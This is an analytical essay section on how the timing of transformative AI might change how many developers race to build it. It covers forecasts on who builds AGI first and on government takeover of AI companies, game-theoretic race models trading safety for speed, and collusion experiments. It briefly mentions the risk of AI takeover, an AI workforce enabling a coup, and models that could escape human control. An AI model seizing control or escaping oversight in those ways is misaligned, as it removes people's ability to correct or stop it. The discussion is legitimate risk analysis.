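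The note's two authors, named in it as Mia and Will, made separate estimates. Will put the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95 per cent in the 2027 case, 80 per cent in 2035 and 50 per cent in 2045. Neither author estimated the number of developers or the chance that today's companies would still lead. Their estimates are therefore relevant to whether AGI arriving later would mean different developers, but not to whether it would mean more of them.

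### How the builder affects the value of the future

Both authors also estimated how good the future would be if AI systems do not take control from people. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that reaching one requires clearing four hurdles. Each chance in the table assumes the hurdles above it are cleared, and multiplying all four gives the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 1.

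| Chance of | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
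| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Mia's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 comes out highest for both authors either way.

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Will put the risk of this at 50 per cent if China dominates and at 10 to 20 per cent if the United States does, depending on the year. In the 2035 case, Will gave some country a 75 per cent chance of becoming dominant. With an American risk of 10 per cent, the total risk is:

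0.75 × (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.135

That leaves the 86.5 per cent in the table. In the 2027 case, the risk is higher because some country is more likely to dominate (90 per cent) and the American risk is about 20 per cent. In the 2045 case, dominance is less likely, at 60 per cent, but China wins half the time.

In Mia's figures, most of the risk shifts from the United States to China between 2027 and 2045. The total risk in 2027 is about 24 per cent, with 19 points from a coup in a dominant United States and 5 from a dominant China. By 2045 the American part falls to about 2 points and the Chinese part rises to 25. Their sum is slightly higher than the rounded figure in the table.

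China may account for much of the difference between Will's values for 2035 and 2045. If the American chance of winning stayed at 95 per cent in 2045, and the chance of good enough values stayed at its 2035 level, the value for 2045 would be 0.067, almost the same as for 2035. But Will also had other reasons for lowering the chance of good values. Both authors used the same 50 per cent risk for China at every date without calculating it, and Chinese politics could change a good deal in twenty years.

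The estimates leave out the risk of takeover by AI itself, which Forethought thinks is lower on longer timelines. Will's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal, so even a slightly lower risk of takeover in 2045 would make it the better date. On Mia's figures, the chance of avoiding takeover would have to be a third to a half higher in 2045 than in 2027 for 2045 to be better. Neither set of estimates is a strong reason to hope for AI as early as 2027.

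The authors warned that another model, or even "creating these estimates on a different day, could easily lead us to switch" and rank 2027 first. They had initially expected longer timelines to be best, but became unsure mainly because they had underestimated how much China's growing chance of dominance would matter.

### Few developers and concentrated power

Having few developers may make agreement easier, but it also makes it easier for one of them to dominate. If the first developer to automate AI research gained a large lead over the rest, a few executives or officials might control a huge AI workforce. That workforce could do the work of soldiers, analysts and civil servants, whose cooperation a coup would normally need.

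Mia put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 per cent for 2027, 10 per cent for 2035 and 7 per cent for 2045. The risk falls partly because a slower takeoff gives other people more time to notice and respond. An agreement to slow down would also give them more time, but if it slowed a few companies equally, it could leave the same people in charge.

In June 2026, the combined forecast of 78 users of the forecasting website Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance that an AI company would dominate the economy five years after AGI. This is much lower than Forethought's figure for a related danger, but Forethought's question is broader, covering about a century and including governments as well as companies.

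### Which company or country comes first

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025. When 61 people had answered, the combined forecast gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 34.6 per cent chance, OpenAI 21.2 and Anthropic 18.2. By June 2026, Anthropic had risen to 26.4 per cent and passed OpenAI, while Alphabet had hardly moved. The three companies' chances then added up to 81 per cent.

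At that time, Metaculus's median date for AGI was December 2032, though far more people had answered that question. If forecasters on the two questions had roughly the same expectations, they thought today's leaders would probably stay ahead for another six years. That is some evidence against unfamiliar companies taking the lead within a few years.

The favourite in prediction markets depends partly on how the question is worded. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft 29 per cent in November 2025, Google 24, Anthropic 12 and a government 9. The winner must reveal its system publicly, so a company that built AGI in secret could lose to a slower rival that announced it. The Information found two other Manifold markets that favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first.

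By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 per cent chance that a for-profit company would build the first AGI, and an 11 per cent chance that a government project would. On an older Metaculus question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), forecasters in July 2025 gave a company 76 per cent and a government 15 per cent. The probabilities for that question's six options added up to 106 per cent, so small differences between such figures mean little.

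Forecasts about countries are scarcer. In June 2026, 49 people on Metaculus expected the United States to be about two months ahead on 1 January 2027 in research engineering, in mathematics and in a broader set of capabilities. CAISI measured a much larger lead, six to eight months, over leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. If the forecasters are right, Will's 95 per cent for 2027 must depend mostly on something other than the current lead, such as America's larger supply of chips.

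### A government takeover or merger

A government could also change who builds AI by taking over a company or merging several into one project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explored this in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates most of its research in 2027. China steals one of its models, which intensifies the race, and the US government becomes more involved. In one of the two endings, the government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American rivals, which leaves fewer developers.

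Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to write what they thought most likely about government involvement, then had to fill in many details. A single story gives no probability for a takeover. It also makes one company's lead seem more likely than it may be, since several companies could keep releasing models of similar strength.

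A merger would end the race among American companies and let one authority set the pace of development. A government might also protect models from theft better than a company could, and a democratic government answers to voters. But a single project would have no domestic rival to keep it in check, and a few officials would control its models. Forethought adds that safety researchers would probably find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project than in today's companies. Forethought also expects government control to be more likely the later transformative AI arrives.

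Adam Thierer opposed government control or ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observed that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous enough to be an exception. Government control would also be difficult in practice because AI companies, unlike the Manhattan Project, have private investors and customers across the economy.

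Prediction questions put the chance of a takeover well above zero:

- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project before 2029. The forecast was 20 per cent in November 2025 and 23 per cent in June 2026, when 111 people had answered.
- Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, asks whether the government will take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. The odds were 37 per cent on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and 40 per cent in June, according to Octagon AI.
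- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14 per cent in April 2026, with very few traders. Power to override the company's board on core decisions would be enough for a yes.

Kalshi's question covers an extra year, which explains only part of its higher figure. If the risk is constant over time, a 23 per cent chance by the end of 2028 implies about 30 per cent by the end of 2029. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the questions' wording or in who made the forecasts.

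Partial ownership would not meet Kalshi's test. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that President Trump floated the idea in June 2026. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Trump later said he might take stakes in the two companies, and pointed to the government's stake of about 9.9 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits but hardly change who builds the models.

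The government could also start its own project alongside the companies. In October 2026, Metaculus's median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes was February 2028, and its median date for AGI was November 2030. Yet forecasters gave a government project only an 11 per cent chance of building AGI first. These forecasts are compatible if the project starts too late or pays private companies to do the work. But different people answered each question, and some answers were out of date, since the range for the launch began in July 2026, which had already passed.

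### The hidden effect of the date

Except for Forethought's, nearly all these forecasts combine a guess about when AGI will arrive with a guess about who will lead by then. If someone accepts Will's chances of an American winner at each date, and gives AGI a 50 per cent probability of arriving in 2027, 30 per cent in 2035 and 20 per cent in 2045, the overall chance of an American winner is about 82 per cent. Swapping the probabilities for 2027 and 2045 lowers it to 68 per cent, with no change in who is expected to lead at each date.

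A deadline can mix forecasts of who will build AGI with forecasts of when. The Manifold market *Will China or the US announce AGI* resolves to no if neither country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so its price should fall when people expect AGI later, even if their view of the two countries stays the same.

The small number of forecasters is another weakness. By June 2026, only three people had answered a Metaculus question about nationalising particular AI companies. Agreement between platforms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their users follow the same news and benchmarks and may read one another's forecasts.

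It will be hard to learn how good these forecasters are, since Metaculus's question about the first developer of AGI doesn't close until 2075. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) offers an earlier test, on who will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, before June 2027. A good record on that question would be weak evidence of accuracy about 2045, when the leading developer may depend on industries and governments very different from today's.

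## Formal models of races with few or many developers

Nobody has raced to build transformative AI before, so researchers use game theory to study whether a few developers would race less than many. They specify what each developer wants and what it can do, then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. These models show which assumptions make a small group safer, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

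### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

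A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Precautions can change a team's score by at most 1, so the size of μ determines how much the team can gain by cutting corners. If μ is 10, capability nearly always decides the race, and if μ is 0.1, recklessness does.

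Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets e more than if a rival had built it. The team gains ε × se/μ.
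- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The team loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three, 80 per cent with five and 88 per cent with eight.

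The number of teams affects only the loss. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so its carelessness will probably not matter, and it has less reason to be careful. But the risk is already high with two or three teams, the number of developers at the very front in 2026 by the strict count. On these figures, having three teams instead of eight lowers the risk of disaster by 21 percentage points, to two in three.

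### When more teams make the race safer

Results change when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

A team takes full precautions once its capability x reaches en − e + 1, because it then expects to win without cutting corners. A weak team expects to win only if all the others are even weaker.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, for a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety that high without being overtaken. A leader with a lead of at least e can take full precautions.

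The table gives the risk of disaster for two sets of values, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Whose capability each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | μ = 1, e = 1: five teams | μ = 4, e = 0.5: two teams | μ = 4, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

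Five teams are slightly safer than two in one case, where each team knows only its own capability, μ is 4 and e is 0.5. A team then takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5 when there are two teams, or at least 3 when there are five. Any team with a capability below 3 is therefore more careless with four rivals than with one.

However, the winner is the most capable team, and the best of five is usually better than the best of two. With two teams, both fall below the limit of 1.5 in 14 per cent of races. With five, all fall below the limit of 3 in 24 per cent. The winner therefore cuts corners more often with five teams, but to a lesser extent, because the best of five weak teams tends to be only just below the limit. The winner's average risk in those races is 17 per cent with five teams and 33 per cent with two. Multiplying this risk by the share of races in which it arises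 gives an overall risk of 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two.

The exception is narrow. With e at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already only about 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to change their number.

When all capabilities are public, extra teams always increase the danger because they shrink the leader's lead. With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second is μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. A large group with one clear leader can still be safer than two teams that are almost level. Published test scores have made today's race more like this version of the model than it was in 2013, at least for released AI models.

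### Who the rivals are

In this model, who the developers are affects the risk through e. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on e and n only through their product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. If μ is 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 take full precautions, while two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

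If transformative AI came later, and by then a Chinese company had replaced one of three American ones, n would stay at three but e would probably rise. Two companies whose founders fell out with each other could also have a high e. Trust between developers, shared technology or joint projects would lower e. An early date therefore helps only if today's leaders mind losing to one another less than future rivals would.

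All the teams in the model fear a disaster equally and have the same enmity, e, which is distinct from carelessness. The model therefore can't represent one reckless company among several careful ones.

### A race during takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its compute goes to making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A slower developer has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, which lowers the danger, but it also spends longer at each level, which raises the danger.

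A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys them all. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan calls the reduction in total danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. It is measured in *cumulative hazard*, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff. A racing developer slows down only if the value of a month is at least as high as this hurdle:

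Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25 per cent.
- κ measures how much the prize depends on speed. At the value Gan uses, 0.075, a one-year head start makes a developer's odds against a rival 2.5 times as good.
- π is the prize's share of everything the surviving industry is worth, Π/(Π + NB). With three developers it is a half.

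The hurdle comes from comparing what a developer loses and gains by waiting. By waiting a month, it loses r because the payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. In return, the total danger falls by only one Nth of the value of a month, since the developer's own models cause only that share of the danger. Setting the loss equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives the hurdle. For three developers it is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

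A rule that slows everyone equally doesn't affect who wins the prize, and it reduces the danger from every developer at once. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 per cent a month. A developer with no rivals would have the same hurdle, because the formula also reduces to r when N is 1.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
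| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In this model, most of the risk appears with the first rival. Going from one developer to two adds 47 percentage points to the risk, a third developer adds 22 and a fourth adds 6. With four developers, each already spends all the compute it can on capability research, so a fifth makes no difference. If three developers would already be racing in an early takeoff, the extra developers in a later one can't add much risk.

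### How much depends on the inputs

These percentages follow from assumed inputs. Gan took the 75 per cent risk and the 18-month takeoff for three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which based those figures on judgement. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The 75 per cent in the table is therefore an input, and only the differences between it and the other rows are results.

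If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 4 per cent, and the hurdle for three racing developers falls to 1.7 per cent a month. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes developers spend exactly half their compute on research, because impatience and shared danger alone make them spend more than that. The calibration also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.

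The common rule in the table is also extreme, since it stretches an 18-month takeoff to almost six years, which hardly any industry would do. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the risk is 47 per cent, only slightly below the 53 per cent for two developers racing without a rule.

Making a head start less valuable or developers more careful can lower the risk about as much as going from three developers to two. With three developers, the risk falls to 49 per cent if a head start matters half as much, and to 54 per cent if every developer spends 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5. In the second case, the developers respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which undoes part of the benefit.

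### Does another developer add danger of its own?

In the main version of Gan's model, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of developers, as long as they all work at the same pace. Adding a developer only reduces the share for which each of the others is responsible. This isolates the effect of rivalry but leaves out the danger that one more set of powerful models might bring.

In a second version, every developer adds a fixed amount of danger, so a new rival doesn't reduce the share of their own danger that existing developers take into account. But it still makes the prize a smaller part of the industry's total value. As a result, the hurdle rises from about 7.5 per cent with two developers to 8.3 with three, then falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Each developer may therefore slow down when a fourth or fifth joins.

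In the cases Gan calculated, with one to five developers, total risk still rises with each developer added because there are more sources of danger. This numerical result doesn't hold for every possible set of inputs. Because total risk can rise anyway, evidence that each company behaves a little more cautiously in a crowded field wouldn't show that the field had become safer.

### If everyone published everything

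The race in Gan's model also slows if every developer publishes its capabilities research immediately and in full. Nobody can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research also advances everyone's models, so each developer has to consider the danger from all of them. The hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

Real publication is far from this. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by several months, and in Gan's contest a six-month head start still multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.6. Companies also keep much of their research private, and the model leaves out the fact that whatever they publish reaches foreign rivals.

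One developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three developers adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A voluntary promise would also be hard to keep, since each developer would gain by speeding up again.

Restraint spreads more easily when there are few developers. When one of N developers slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each would keep anyway, and otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two developers. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and with five, more than fifteen times. This supports the claim that a small group can slow down more easily, even though it may race hard until one developer starts to slow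 down.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, each developer that joins the race brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and varies the number of firms sharing them. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Merging firms would have the opposite effect.

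They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, suggests this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while they keep investing in it. A rule that binds every firm would relieve them of the pressure to race.

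Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, but more likely when the number is above it. Limits on compute could therefore make a catastrophe more likely when there are only a few firms. Because the effect of growing budgets would also depend on the number of firms, there is some reason to prefer a small field even if the time until AGI is long.

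Their model is more encouraging for a firm that wants to slow down alone. If the firm can credibly commit to a slower pace, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect, lowering the risk even though it added a developer.

### Why two might be the worst number

One of the three economists had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a single developer is safest, two are the most reckless, and each developer becomes more careful as the number rises above two.

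The results differ because the models make different assumptions about which developers can cause a disaster. In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause one, so a team with many rivals worries less about its own risks. In Polborn's model, every developer's technology is in use, and the developer with the loosest restrictions determines the danger for everyone. A developer that loosens its restrictions further than the rest therefore adds the full extra risk, however many rivals it has. But it gains less from doing so when it has many rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins.

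Polborn found that all developers choose the same level of restriction in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. A developer stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. So the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most, sets the pace for all of them. In simplified notation, the pressure on it to loosen its restrictions further is:

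d × (N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

Here, d is how much a technological advantage decides the competition, and v is how much the most reckless developer values winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The developers can keep restrictions at a given level only if this pressure to loosen them is no greater than the percentage by which the developers' chance of survival would fall if they loosened restrictions by one more per cent.

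If d is 1 and v is 0.5, the pressure is 0.100 with two developers, 0.095 with three and 0.073 with five. If v is 5 instead, it is 0.36 with two, 0.42 with three and 0.40 with five. The pressure is higher with two developers than with three only when v is below 1, which means that even the most reckless developer fears a catastrophe more than it values winning. Polborn's result therefore depends on this condition.

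In this model, having mostly careful leaders doesn't help if one is reckless. A longer wait could therefore do harm by bringing in a single developer with a very high v, or do good by removing one. If newcomers are unpredictable, each one might also be more reckless than any existing developer, and that risk could easily outweigh the small benefit of having more competitors.

### When two firms can hold back

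In most of these models, developers choose once and stick to it, whereas real companies watch one another and can change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A firm's top speed is 1, and g is between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the safety level, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

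A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β, where α is larger than β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety level worth as much as it is under the actual, rising rate. In the main version, where firms respond only to their current positions, there are three cases:

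- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Restraint here means that two firms keep pace with safety research when neither is ahead. A firm that has fallen behind may still race until it catches up.

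In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard is constant once a firm passes the safety level. Over the time a racing firm would take to increase its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still, a hazard of 0.5 gives a 39 per cent chance of disaster and a hazard of 1 gives 63 per cent. Two firms would therefore accept considerable danger to themselves before restraint became possible. The disaster costs them only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they cared about wider losses.

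In the middle case, the leader slows down if it believes that its rival will also hold back after catching up. Against a rival that will race forever, the leader would give up its advantage for only a short period of safety. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, slowing down against such a rival lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5 per cent, which is enough to keep it racing. Two firms could therefore race even though both would prefer that neither did.

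Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the hazard is constant, the limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then has less of an advantage over keeping pace with safety. A firm that puts more weight on future profits also has more reason to hold back. Waiting may therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of developers. If safety research moves faster in 2045 than it does now, two companies that can't hold back today might be able to then.

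Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can build up a lead before they respond. When the danger is moderate, restraint then holds only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Restraint can hold with any delay when the danger is very high, but it fails however short the delay when the danger is very low. In 2026, leading companies held back some of their best models, partly for safety, but by this reasoning doing so makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal progress could shorten the delay.

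In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams usually become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. They choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward a slower rival by slowing down too. Openness therefore seems more useful when developers can respond to one another over time, which a lasting agreement also needs.

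### Entry, unequal leaders, liability and customers

All these models fix the number of developers before the race starts, while the argument for short timelines is about developers that appear as everyone waits. A common rule lasting 69 months, as in Gan's calculation, would leave plenty of time for new developers to appear, since xAI got close to the front in less than two years. The rule would have to bind companies that didn't exist when it began, or the original developers would hold back while newcomers raced. None of the models calculates how the prospect of newcomers would change the leaders' pace today.

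Most of the results also assume that developers start from equal positions. The 2013 model with public capabilities is an exception, in which a large lead allows complete safety. In Gan's contest, a lead of seven weeks, typical of recent years, would improve a developer's odds by only 13 per cent. A leader that began takeoff with much more compute than its rivals might have room to slow down, but it might also think it could win outright.

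*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players who each decide when to deploy AGI in a race already under way. Both lose the same amount, D, in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. This loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first, so a larger D doesn't make either player wait. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because their leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, while Tan's player expects its rival to deploy anyway. Legal liability could change what a developer loses when its own AI causes harm.

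Tan calculates that a private penalty of 2D, the total harm to both players, would remove the cases in which they deploy despite expecting a loss. No court could collect this penalty after human extinction, but Tan argues that the same flaws can also cause smaller disasters, for which a company could be made to pay, so liability could still deter it beforehand. However, a company can lose no more than its entire value, so liability beyond that amount would not deter it further.

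A windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI, also reduces the reason to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that, when no clear leader has emerged, such a promise can in theory bring complete safety and leave every firm better off. In the 2013 model, the promise lowers e, because a firm loses less if a rival wins. Companies would probably agree most readily while each still thinks it could lose.

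Customers who value reliability could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. Reliable products might bring in enough customers and money to halve that loss. If nobody knows anyone's capability and μ and e are both 1, the risk would then fall from 80 to 60 per cent with five teams, and from 50 per cent to zero with two. This adjustment isn't part of the original model, and it assumes that buyers reward the kind of safety that prevents disasters. Customers may quickly leave a company if its coding assistant deletes their files, but they have little way of knowing whether its next model could escape human control.

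## Experiments on racing and on agreement in groups

Economists who study price-fixing have a standard condition for when a group can keep an agreement that no court will enforce. It is relevant to AI because in a safety agreement, as in a cartel, all the members do better if everyone holds back, but each could gain by breaking the agreement before the others respond.

### How much time an agreement needs

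In the standard game, n firms sell the same product and set their prices simultaneously each round. The cheapest seller gets all the customers. If all the firms charge the same high price, each earns 1/n of the total profit. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole profit for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

Let δ be the weight a firm puts on profit one round later, between 0 and 1. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/n in this round, δ/n in the next, δ²/n in the one after and so on, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − δ)). Breaking it is worth 1. As Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, show, an agreement can therefore last if:

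δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

If firms discount the future only because the game may end, δ is the chance of another round. The expected number of rounds left, counting the current one, is then 1/(1 − δ), and the condition is that this number is at least n.

For AI developers, a round is the time it takes to detect a breach and respond to it, which the table assumes is three months. The last column differs only in assuming that a breach wins the race outright and earns a prize worth P rounds of the whole industry's profit, with P set at 4, or one year's profit. A developer that keeps the agreement still has a 1/n chance of the prize when the race ends. The expected number of rounds must then be at least n + (n − 1)P.

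| Developers | Highest chance that the race ends in any three months | Shortest expected time left | Shortest expected time left if a breach wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 33% | 9 months | 33 months |
| 6 | 17% | 18 months | 6.5 years |
| 8 | 12.5% | 24 months | 9 years |

Short timelines therefore both help and hurt an agreement, because they reduce the number of developers and the number of rounds left. Three developers who expect the race to last another six months can't keep an agreement, since they have two rounds and need three. Six developers who expect another five years have 20 rounds and need only six. But the six will also have few rounds left once transformative AI is close. With nine months left, they would fail, while three developers would just succeed. If the six can see the end coming, their agreement may collapse well before then.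 Fewer developers are an advantage when the remaining time is equal, so a lot depends on how long takeoff lasts.

An agreement to slow down also lengthens the race, which helps the agreement last. Faster detection helps too. If developers could discover and answer a breach in six weeks instead of three months, six developers would need only nine months, the same as three developers with slower detection.

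The number of developers matters in this game because a firm that breaks the agreement takes everyone else's customers. A real AI developer probably couldn't do that in three months. If breaking the agreement only doubled its income for one round, an expected length of two rounds would be enough to sustain it, regardless of how many rivals the developer had. The condition shows only that an agreement can last. Competing as hard as possible from the start is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which outcome a real group will reach.

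### Price-fixing in the laboratory

Experiments with people can show which outcome groups tend to reach. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied markets in which two to five firms chose how much to produce. Firms collude by producing less, which raises the price. Pairs of firms sometimes colluded, groups of three tended to produce about as much as they would in a Nash equilibrium, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups were almost as competitive as a market with countless sellers.

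By the strict count, there are also two or three AI developers at the very front, so the difference between two and three could matter a good deal. The evidence on this difference is mixed. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a 2014 experiment, found more collusion with two firms than with three when they couldn't communicate, but the difference was not significant among participants who were managers.

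More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly learned to collude, as in an earlier study of the same length, but no group of four came to collude permanently.

Participants in these experiments could not talk to one another, whereas AI developers can. Fonseca and Normann tested how much difference talking makes. They recruited 168 students at the University of Exeter, put them in groups of two, four, six or eight, and had them play the pricing game with prices from 0 to 100. There were six groups of each size in the main experiment. The groups played 29 rounds in silence, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. As far as the students knew, each round from the twentieth of each phase onward had a five in six chance of being followed by another.

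| Firms | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with messages | Average number of rounds in a row with everyone at 100 | Chance of returning to 100 in the next round after a price below 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 | 1% |

The last two columns cover only the rounds with messages.

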